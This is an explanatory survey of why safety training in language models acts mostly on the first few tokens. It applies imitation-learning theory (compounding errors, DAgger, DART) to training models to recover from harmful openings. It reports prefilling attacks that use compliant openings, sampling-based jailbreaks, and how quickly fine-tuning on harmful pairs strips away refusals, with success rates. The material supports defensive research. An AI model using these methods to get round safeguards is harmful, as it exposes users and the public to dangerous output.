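# Training language models to recover from unsafe states they would not reach on their own

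## How text generation, safety training and prefixes work

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Companies that turn such models into chat assistants also train them to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal usually comes in the opening words of the answer. The model therefore gets little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. Developers have tried to provide that practice by starting the model partway through an unsafe text, often written by a different model, and training it to return to safe behavior. Whether this skill carries over to unsafe text the model writes itself depends on how models generate text and which part of a text each kind of training affects.

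### Tokens, states and policies

A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes the basic loop: the model adds a token to the text, then uses the longer text to predict the next one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

π(next token | prompt, text so far),

and the software that runs the model usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

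π(y₁ … yₙ | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is π, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, so "policy" is another name for the model. A prefix is the opening part of an answer, from which the model continues.

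Each token the model writes becomes part of its next state. Suppose a user asks how to break into someone's house. If the answer opens with "I cannot", nearly every plausible continuation is a refusal. If random sampling instead produces "Sure, here is", the same model has to continue a text that would normally go on to give the instructions. The model is then in an unsafe state, where a harmful completion is likely unless it changes the direction of the answer. In ordinary generation the model cannot delete what it has written, so it can recover only by adding tokens that lead the answer away from the harmful completion.

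### How training teaches refusal, and in which states

Pre-training on a large text collection produces a model that will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The model learns to refuse in later stages of training, which use far less computation. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model it was built on.

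Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt and a good answer. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. To teach refusal, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, so the model trains in states that consist of a harmful request and the first part of a refusal that somebody else wrote. It doesn't train in states where the answer has a harmful opening because, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, people don't naturally write examples that start to comply and then refuse.

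Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore trains in states that it reaches itself, but this does not fully close the gap that SFT leaves. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever reaches a harmful opening, so, Qi and colleagues argue, training can hardly ever penalise the text that follows one. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, a standard set of harmful instructions, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

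Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and, as Türkoğlu notes, generates no fresh answers during training. It works from a fixed collection of prompts, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)].

Here π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. In a safety pair, the preferred answer is typically a refusal and the rejected one complies. DPO therefore does train the model on states inside harmful text, because the probability of the rejected answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. But it only makes the harmful tokens less likely, without showing the model what to write instead.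 Since Δ depends only on the total probability of each answer, a large enough drop in the probability of the rejected answer's first token can satisfy the objective almost by itself.

In reinforcement learning with an automatic safety grader, the model still generates new answers during training, but software scores them instead of people. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) built such a grader at OpenAI, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their grading model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains a short apology, states that the assistant cannot comply, or judges the user. The reward includes a weighted sum of the resulting probabilities. The rules reward compliance with acceptable requests, which discourages over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's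 instructions, but the grader had to be a large model. Average accuracy on the questions was 44% for the smallest model they tried and 94% for the largest.

As in RLHF, the model trains in states that it reaches itself, and a common way of computing the reward signal makes the resulting gap worse. Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, sample 16 answers to each prompt, score them all, and give each answer an advantage:

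advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers that score better than the rest of their group more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are good refusals, the comparison is not useful, and the algorithm that Peng and colleagues use discards the prompt. The more reliably a model refuses at the start, the less this training can teach it about later parts of the answer.

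A failure can be too rare to train on but still common enough to matter in public use. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer to one harmful request in ten thousand. Peng and colleagues train on 1,000 harmful prompts, so 16 ordinary answers to each would contain one or two harmful openings in total. A public service that received a million harmful requests would produce about a hundred, and more if users searched for wordings that made such openings likelier. The one-in-ten-thousand rate is invented, but any small rate would give the same imbalance.

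### Reasoning traces and prefilling

Many current models write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text in which they work through the request, before they answer. The trace is part of the state, so every token of the final answer depends on it. In the set-up that Peng and colleagues use, the reward depends only on the prompt and the final answer, so training reinforces or discourages a trace according to the answer it led to. Traces can be long: Türkoğlu cites a set of competition mathematics problems on which DeepSeek-R1, one of the first openly available reasoning models, averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o, which writes no separate trace, averaged 711 tokens of output. A long trace gives a model more chances to go wrong, but also more chances to notice and correct itself.

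Prefilling means placing chosen text, the prefix, where the model's answer (or trace) would begin and having the model predict the next token from there. The format doesn't mark the prefix as text the model did not generate, although its wording may reveal this. The technique has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* shows developers how to prefill a single opening brace so that Anthropic's model, Claude, outputs structured data without an introduction. In another example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and the prefix already names green, so Claude only has to supply a reason.

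A harmful prefix works in the same way, and attackers have used this technique. Access to it has since narrowed somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched in February 2026, does not support prefilled assistant messages, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes*. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still prefill any text. Developers can also do this during training, which lets them put a model into a state that it would almost never reach on its own.

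Peng and colleagues used prefilling to test how strongly the start of a reasoning trace affects the rest. They took five reasoning models of different sizes that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and measured how often each gave a safe final answer to 313 harmful prompts. Then they had the other four models continue from the first 200 words of the least safe model's traces. The safest of the five fell from 72% safe answers to 35%. When the least safe model continued from the safest one's openings, it rose from 14% to 51%. Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model trained differently, fell from 95% to 77% on the least safe model's openings and to 84% on the safest one's. The experiment doesn't show why even the safest model's openings made Qwen3-4B less safe. Text from another model might disturb it whatever the content, or, more simply, some of those openings might have been unsafe, since the model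 that wrote them was much less safe than Qwen3-4B.

Prefilling also lets researchers compare two models in the same state. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over all possible next tokens, of the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and it grows as the first model favours tokens to which the second gives little probability.

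The standard measure for whole answers is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack, such as prefilling the answer with a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues compute it over 330 harmful instructions and use GPT-4 to judge whether each answer is harmful.

### Who wrote the prefix, and who wrote the correction

Text is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained, or a very recent one, generated it. Text from any other source is off-policy, whether it comes from another model, a human, a template or a much older version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues sort training methods by this distinction because it determines which states the model trains in. On-policy text trains the model in the states it actually reaches. Off-policy text can show it behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably, but the states in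 that text may differ from those the model reaches, a mismatch known as covariate shift. Off-policy training may then fail to correct errors that arise only in the model's own text.

Papers apply the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" differently to DPO. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) classes DPO as off-policy because it learns from a static dataset. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, counts DPO as on-policy when the model itself wrote the answers. In that study, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers. When it trained on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. Poor data doesn't obviously explain this, since aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings with its own answers, though text good enough for a small model may still be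 too weak for a larger one. These experiments did not concern safety, but they give a reason to check where training text comes from before assessing its quality.

Each example in recovery training contains two texts, an unsafe prefix and a correction. The correction is the text after the prefix that training rewards or imitates. Either text can come from the model being trained or from another source, which gives four combinations. Peng and colleagues, for instance, take unsafe prefixes from a different model but let the model in training write the continuation, and they compute the training signal only on the tokens after the prefix. Their method is on-policy with respect to the rewarded tokens but off-policy with respect to the starting states.

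| | The learner makes the correction | Someone else makes the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **The learner makes the mistake** | A learner drifts out of her lane and steers back, and the instructor tells her how well she did. | A learner drifts out of her lane, and the instructor takes the wheel to show her the way back. |
| **Someone else makes the mistake** | The instructor steers the car out of its lane, then hands over the wheel for the learner to bring it back. | The learner watches a film in which another driver drifts out of lane and recovers. |

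Where the correction comes from affects whether the learner can carry it out with the skills she has. The source of the mistake also matters, because it affects whether she practises in situations she will actually get into. If her instructor always steers towards the kerb, she may become very good at avoiding kerbs when her own habit is to brake too late.

Foreign prefixes, which are openings the model would never write itself, are convenient for training language models because a model that refuses reliably writes very few unsafe openings, while a less careful model will write thousands on request. Using them would have no drawback if turning back from unsafe text were a single general skill. But if the skill is tied to the kind of text in which the model learned it, training could produce excellent scores on prefilled tests and barely reduce the model's own failures. The question is whether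 a model that learns to turn back from foreign prefixes will also turn back from its own mistakes.

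## What imitation learning says about states missing from the training data

Robotics researchers encountered a version of this problem in the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle by copying a human driver. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that when the network drove by itself, it would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to get back. The human had driven well, so the recordings contained few examples of what to do there.

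Imitation learning is the study of how programs learn multi-step tasks from an expert's demonstrations. Its theorems quantify how much harm states missing from the training data can do, and how much different kinds of extra data help.

### Copying an expert driver

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task, a recorder stores each state with the action the expert took there, and the learner trains by supervised learning to predict the action from the state. For a car, the state might be a camera image and the action a steering angle. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on text, with human-written answers as demonstrations.

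The theory uses the horizon T, which is the number of decisions in one run, and the error rate ε, which is the probability, averaged over the T steps, that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. Developers can estimate ε by holding back some of the expert's recordings and testing the learner on them. But once the learner drives, its steering determines what the camera records next, and a test on held-back recordings can't detect the resulting covariate shift.

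A learner can even achieve a low ε in a way that makes the shift worse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A human who is braking is almost always still braking a fraction of a second later, so a learner that can see its previous action predicts the recordings very well by repeating it. On the road, if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking and stays stuck. Spencer and colleagues argue that such failures are ordinary covariate shift, because the learner would get this right with unlimited data from every kind of situation. Other researchers had attributed them to the learner confusing causes with correlations.

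### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for each moment off the road), that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner's error rate in the expert's states is ε. Write J for the expected total cost of a run. Then

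J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The argument follows the learner up to its first mistake:

1. Before that mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is still in a state that the expert could have reached, and it has paid the same costs.
2. Let ε₁, ε₂, … ε_T be the error rates at each step in the expert's states, so that their average is ε. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t.
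3. After the mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε tells us nothing about its behaviour. In the worst case it pays 1 at step t and at every later step, while the expert would have paid nothing. That is an extra cost of T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
4. Adding up the steps gives at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

If the error rate is the same at every step, we can calculate the cost for a learner that never recovers. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write it as a sum over the possible times of the first mistake:

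Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + (T − 2)ε(1 − ε)² + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.9 steps. About 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, and the first one falls about halfway through on average, so such a run loses roughly fifty steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps.

The theorem gives a bound of 10 for these numbers, about twice the sum, because it has to cover learners whose mistakes come early. A learner that errs only on the first step, with probability 0.1, still has an average error rate of 0.001 over the run. If that error ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is exactly 10, so the bound can't be lowered without further assumptions.

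The same thing happens when a program predicts a sequence and uses each output as the input for the next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner always receives the correct previous output during training. At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes when the learner uses its own outputs instead.

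### How recovery keeps the cost linear

In the worst case above, the learner never gets back on the road. Ross and colleagues analyse what happens when recovery is possible. Suppose the learner takes one action and the expert controls the rest of the run. Recoverability, u, is an upper limit on how much higher the cost is from that step on than if the expert had acted at that step too. The limit applies to every action and every state that the learner can reach. If the expert can steer back into the lane within three steps, u is at most 3. On a cliff road, u may be close to T.

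Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the states that the *learner* visits. The theorem is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

To see why, imagine a series of runs in which the learner drives for the first k steps and the expert drives for the rest. The expert drives throughout when k = 0, and the learner does when k = T. Raising k by one gives the learner one more decision, in a state it reached by its own driving. The learner's choice there differs from the expert's with probability ε on average, and a different choice adds at most u to the cost. Going from k = 0 to k = T takes T such changes, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

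With u = 3, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.3. The gap between the two cases widens quickly on longer runs:

| Horizon T (ε = 0.001) | Expected extra cost if the learner never recovers | Upper limit with recovery within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 3 |

The two columns use the same ε, but it is much harder to achieve in the second. A cloned driver might make one error in a thousand in the middle of the lane, where the expert stays, and choose wrongly half the time at the edge of the road. Its error rate would still be 0.001 in the expert's states but could be far higher in its own. Also, u describes how well the *expert* can get back, and an easy way back is of little use to a learner that hasn't learned what the expert would do at the edge of the road.

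### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

The linear theorem calls for a low error rate in the learner's own states, and the obvious way to get one is to train there. The difficulty is that the states change whenever the learner does. Ross and colleagues deal with this by repetition, in an algorithm called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first learner by behaviour cloning.
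2. Let the current learner drive, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action she would have taken.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, and train a new learner on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the learner that does best in validation.

The expert only has to say what she would have done, without taking control. In an optional variant, she makes each decision in the learner's place with some probability, which falls from round to round. This helps when the first learners are so bad that they mostly visit states a better learner would never reach.

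The guarantee comes from online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a policy in each round and then receives a score for it. Here, the score in round i is the policy's error in the states that the round-i learner visited. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average score over N rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight as N grows. Training on all the data so far has this property when the training loss is bounded and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). If the learners' average error in their own states is close to the hindsight optimum, at least one learner's error must be no higher than that average.

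Call the hindsight optimum ε_N, the average loss of the best single policy over all the states from all N rounds. Suppose also that the loss is at least as large as the probability of disagreeing with the expert, that any help from the expert at the wheel fades exponentially, and that each round supplies unlimited driving data. Then, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the learners satisfies

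J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant that does not grow with T.

With only a fixed number of runs per round, the number of rounds the proof requires grows with u²T². The guarantee doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in their weights. More rounds also won't make ε_N small if no single policy available to the learner can match the expert both in the lane and at the edge of the road.

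In practice, DAgger has needed far fewer rounds than expected from the theory. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game in which a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. A linear controller learned to steer from tiny images, using a human expert and about 1,000 recorded steps (one lap) per round. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. After 5 rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

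In the DAgger experiment with *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A player trained only on the expert's demonstrations would end up pressed against an obstacle and stay there. It could have freed itself by jumping, but no demonstration contained that situation. DAgger's learners also got stuck in early rounds, but they then received the expert's labels for those positions and learned to jump.

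The gain was smaller in a third test, on handwritten words. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, always correctly labelled in training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that only a small part of the classifier's input depended on its own earlier output. Each letter came with its own image, which limited how much an early misreading could affect later ones. Covariate shift does the most damage when the learner's input depends mostly on its own past actions.

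### DART: disturbing the expert instead

DAgger lets the learner make mistakes and trains it on someone else's corrections. But Laskey and colleagues note that people find it tedious to label a robot's actions after the fact, a half-trained robot may damage something, and retraining after every round takes computation.

An alternative, DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), leaves the expert in control and adds random noise to her actions. If the noise pushes the car towards the kerb, she steers back, and the recording then contains a recovery. As in ordinary behaviour cloning, the learner never drives during data collection, so both the mistakes and the corrections come from outside it. However, the artificial mistakes are meant to resemble the learner's.

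DART adjusts the amount and direction of the noise over several rounds. It collects demonstrations with an initial noise setting, trains a learner on them, and measures how the learner's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states. It then sets the noise to match the pattern of those differences and scales it to the total error the designers expect from the finished learner. After repeating these steps, it trains the final learner on all the demonstrations.

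The theory behind this choice limits how misleading the training states can be. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total loss on the noisy demonstrations and its expected total loss on its own runs differ by at most

T × √(½ × KL),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's distribution over whole runs to that of the noisy expert. Noise that makes the expert's runs look more like the learner's therefore tightens the limit. For an expert with no randomness of her own and a learner that still makes some errors, Laskey and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise reduces this divergence. But that is a reduction in an upper limit, so the actual shift might not fall. The proof also assumes that the noise doesn't change the expert's intended actions, and a person whose steering wheel keeps twitching may well drive differently. If the learner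 can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data, noise brings no improvement.

In simulated walking tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. On the most complex task, which used a humanoid, it needed as little as a third of the computation. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert. In a test with four human supervisors and a real robot that had to reach an object through clutter, DART did 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. These results are good evidence that a learner can benefit from mistakes it did not make. But DART fits its noise to the learner's errors, so the results don't show that every kind of mistake would help.

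Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, go further and collect no new demonstrations. They work with robots that plan a sequence of movements at once. During training, they slightly alter the robot's reading of its own position in a recorded demonstration and require only the later part of the planned sequence to match the recording, which leaves the robot free to find its own way back during the first few steps. The usual practice of adding noise to the input while keeping the whole target sequence mostly teaches a robot to ignore the disturbance. Park and Lee's method instead specifies where the robot should rejoin the demonstrated path, and it raised average success across 51 simulated manipulation tasks. Their theoretical analysis covers only small disturbances, after which it still makes sense to return to the old path.

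### When interaction helps, and when it cannot

Asking the expert for corrections sometimes achieves nothing. Rajaraman and colleagues consider tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a learner that gets N demonstrations, or N runs during which it may ask the expert what to do. The learner doesn't know in advance how actions lead from one state to another. They prove that for every learning algorithm there is some task on which the expected extra cost is at least of the order of

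|S|T²/N,

up to the obvious maximum of T. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and even if the learner may ask questions throughout. Plain behaviour cloning achieves the same rate with a deterministic expert, so in the worst case DAgger can't improve on it.

The proof uses a task in which the learner cannot recover from mistakes. In all but one state, any action other than the expert's sends the learner to a dead end, where it gets no reward for the rest of the run. No action leads out of the dead end, so asking the expert what to do there doesn't help. In the linear theorem, u is about T for this task, so uTε is no better than T²ε.

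In a follow-up paper, *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show that interaction does help when such dead ends are excluded. They assume that no single wrong action loses more than μ in total reward if the expert takes over afterwards, which is the same idea as u. A learner that can question the expert during its own runs then falls short of the expert's total reward by at most about μ|S|T/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For any learner that only has recordings of the expert, the worst-case shortfall still grows as |S|T²/N. Mario against the wall is a small example of this, because the way out was easy but the recordings didn't show it.

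Spencer and colleagues ask when recordings are enough. They set aside the problem of limited data by assuming unlimited demonstrations, and distinguish three regimes:

- **Easy.** The expert's policy is one that the learner could represent exactly. With enough data, ε falls to zero, and behaviour cloning works however long the horizon.
- **Hard.** The learner can't represent the expert exactly, so some error remains, and it reaches states that the expert never visits. Without further access to the expert, the cost can grow as T²ε. Interaction reduces this to order Tε when mistakes are recoverable.
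- **Goldilocks.** Some error remains, but the expert does occasionally visit every state that the learner reaches. No state is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's.

The coverage measure C links the two main theorems. An error rate of ε in the expert's states can be at most Cε in the learner's, so the linear theorem gives behaviour cloning an extra cost of at most uTCε. The quadratic bound also holds, so the extra cost is at most the smaller of the two. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, a learner that visits some states up to ten times as often as the expert (C = 10) has an extra cost of at most 3, compared with 10 from the quadratic bound. For these values of T and u, the coverage argument improves on the quadratic bound only when C is below about 33.

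In the Goldilocks regime, a method called ALICE can remove the factor C without asking the expert for anything new. It runs the learner in a simulator to find out which states the learner visits, then uses this to correct the training on the old recordings, for example by giving more weight to states that the learner visits more often than the expert did. This only works if the recordings contain those states, because a missing state has no examples to reweight.

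Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime. They found that popular imitation-learning benchmarks were in the easy regime, where behaviour cloning performed excellently. A good result on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle compounding errors.

### How log loss can avoid the horizon penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, but a developer may care more about how the learner improves with each extra demonstration. Researchers showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning can avoid the horizon penalty by this measure if it trains with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. Log loss is also the usual loss in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

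Let L be the learner's expected total log loss over a whole demonstration by a deterministic expert. If the learner assigns a combined probability of p to the expert's actions in a demonstration, it departs from them at some point with probability 1 − p. This is at most −log p, the total log loss for that demonstration, so the learner's chance of departing from the expert during a run is at most L. If the total penalty for a run is at most R, the learner's expected penalty exceeds the expert's by at most R × L.

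By itself, this is no improvement. In the running example, L is about 0.1 and R is 100, which gives 10 again. The improvement comes from how fast the learner's error falls as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose that the n demonstrations are independent, and that the expert is deterministic and is one of a finite number of policies, |Π|, that the learner could represent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most a constant times

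R × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

(The full proof uses a close relative of L, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs.)

The horizon T doesn't appear directly in this expression, but both R and log |Π| can depend on it. If a run is scored only as pass or fail, R is 1 regardless of the run's length. If the learner can lose 1 point at every step, R equals T, and the expression grows linearly with T as long as log |Π| stays fixed. That requires the learner to use the same policy, with the same parameters, throughout the run. If it had to learn a separate rule for every step, log |Π| would grow in proportion to T, and with R = T the growth would again be quadratic. The result is therefore consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose policies may differ from step to step. If the expert acts partly at random, the expression has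 another term, which shrinks only with the square root of n.

The argument also relies on the learner being able to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible with chess moves or tokens. A steering angle is continuous, so a learner will almost always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls Of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some problems with continuous actions, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on the expert's data will make larger errors in use than on that data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and small disturbances die out exponentially fast.

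The log-loss guarantee works by making the first mistake rare. It applies only to runs that begin as the demonstrations did and in which the learner makes every decision. If a passenger grabs the wheel and points the car at the kerb, or a user prefills a language model's answer, the learner may be in a state it would rarely have reached on its own. In such a state, a low log loss on the expert's runs places no limit on what the learner does next.

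## Why safety training changes mainly the first few tokens

A chat model can refuse harmful requests almost perfectly, yet once a harmful answer has begun, it can behave much as it did before any safety training. Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment in 2024, where "alignment" means the training that makes a model refuse. They call alignment shallow if it changes the probabilities of the base model (the pre-trained model before any of this training) mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Alignment is deep if the model can recover from a harmful opening.

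Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, restate the definition as two conditions on the responses in the training data:

- Up to some early position, the aligned model's next-token probabilities closely match the training data.
- Beyond some later position, they are almost the same as the base model's.

The first condition is enough for a model to pass an ordinary safety test. If the second holds, anyone who gets the model past the later position with harmful text is in effect using the base model.

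### How a safe average can hide an unsafe state

Let h be a harmful response to a prompt x. Its probability is a product of two factors:

π(h | x) = π(first token of h | x) × π(rest of h | x, first token of h).

Training can make a harmful response unlikely by lowering either the probability of its first token or the probability of the rest given that token. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the first probability is 0 and the second is 1. The model then never produces the harmful response in ordinary use, but always completes it if something else supplies the first token.

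A less extreme example shows how hard this is to notice. Any exact text has a minute probability, so let the first factor stand for the chance that an answer opens by complying, and the second for the chance that an answer with such an opening ends up harmful. The numbers for these two models are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening by complying | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of ending in harm after such an opening | 0.95 | 0.03 |
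| Chance of a harmful answer in ordinary use | 0.00095 | 0.00003 |
| Chance of a harmful answer after a prefilled opening | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer to 330 test requests | 27% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries at one request | 61% | 3% |

Both models would probably get a perfect score on a test with 330 harmful requests. But of the responses that enter an unsafe state, only 5% of Model A's still end safely, compared with 97% of Model B's. This share is the recovery rate. More training on the opening could lower Model A's first factor to 0.00003, which would make it as safe as Model B in ordinary use, but a prefilled opening would still lead to harm 95% of the time. Lowering the second factor protects the model both in ordinary use and when the opening is prefilled.

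### Evidence that real models resemble Model A

Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the base and chat versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B.

The researchers first tested how much of the chat models' safety a refusal opening could provide by itself. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 instructions. This fell to 14.4% when the researchers prefilled its answers with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced the rate for Gemma's base version from 85.4% to 1.0%. Without prefilling, the rates for the chat versions were 0% for Llama-2 and 2.1% for Gemma. The base models had received no safety training, but their training data included much text in which people who apologise and decline do not go on to help. A developer could therefore get nearly all of the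 chat models' measured safety by changing only the first few tokens of an answer.

That result shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training uses it. To test this, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write harmful answers to the same instructions. They then fed these answers to the base and chat models and computed the KL divergence between the two at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than deep into the answers, where the chat models predicted nearly the same next tokens as the base models.

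Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. They also listed the tokens to which a Llama base model gave more probability than its chat version did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, with little explicitly harmful content. KL divergence therefore reflects changes in style as well as safety, so a high value in a given state doesn't show that the model has become safer there, although a value near zero is good evidence that training hardly changed its behavior.

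Qi and colleagues measured the behaviour directly by prefilling the opening tokens of the GPT-3.5 answers and letting Llama-2's chat version continue. The attack success rate was 42.1% after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as one would expect if the safety training had mostly affected the opening. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 100 instructions from a different collection and also found that harmful answers became more common as the prefix grew.

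Llama-2 is not as bad as Model A, since 43% of its answers did not count as harmful even after 40 harmful tokens. But its recovery rate may be lower than 43%, because the grader scored each answer from 1 to 5 and Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s as harmful. Some of the remaining answers may have been partly harmful or simply poor.

The same weakness can explain attacks in which the model writes the opening of the answer itself. Some search for a wording of the request that makes a compliant opening more likely. Others repeat the request with different sampling settings, which was enough to get harmful answers from the chat version of Llama-2 on 54.9% of the instructions. Both kinds of attack rely on the model to continue a compliant opening once it has written one.

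Shallow alignment is also easy to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so by the sixth the model had seen each pair about four times. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of the harmful answers, because the chat model had given them the lowest probabilities, and fine-tuning changed the probabilities most there.

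The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that discouraged changes to the first five tokens strongly and changes to later tokens only weakly. The attack success rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments. For Gemma's chat version, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curves because the researchers intervened on the early tokens and the outcome changed. The penalty could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it preserves shallow alignment without deepening it, so this result gives no reason to expect better resistance to prefilling.

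### Why the model's own answers stop teaching recovery

Qi and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because neither human demonstrations nor RLHF gives the model much practice in states where a harmful answer has already begun. To address this, they construct safety recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out the mathematics of the RLHF case. The analysis assumes that training minimises

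λ × (expected harm) + KL(model ‖ base model),

where harm is a score from 0 to 1 for the complete response, and λ sets how much harm matters relative to staying close to the base model. After each token, one can ask how much harm to expect if the model finishes the response itself. Young proves that a position contributes to the gradient of expected harm only to the extent that this expectation depends on which token the model picks there. (The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights.) If every available token leads to the same expected harm, training has no reason to prefer one over another.

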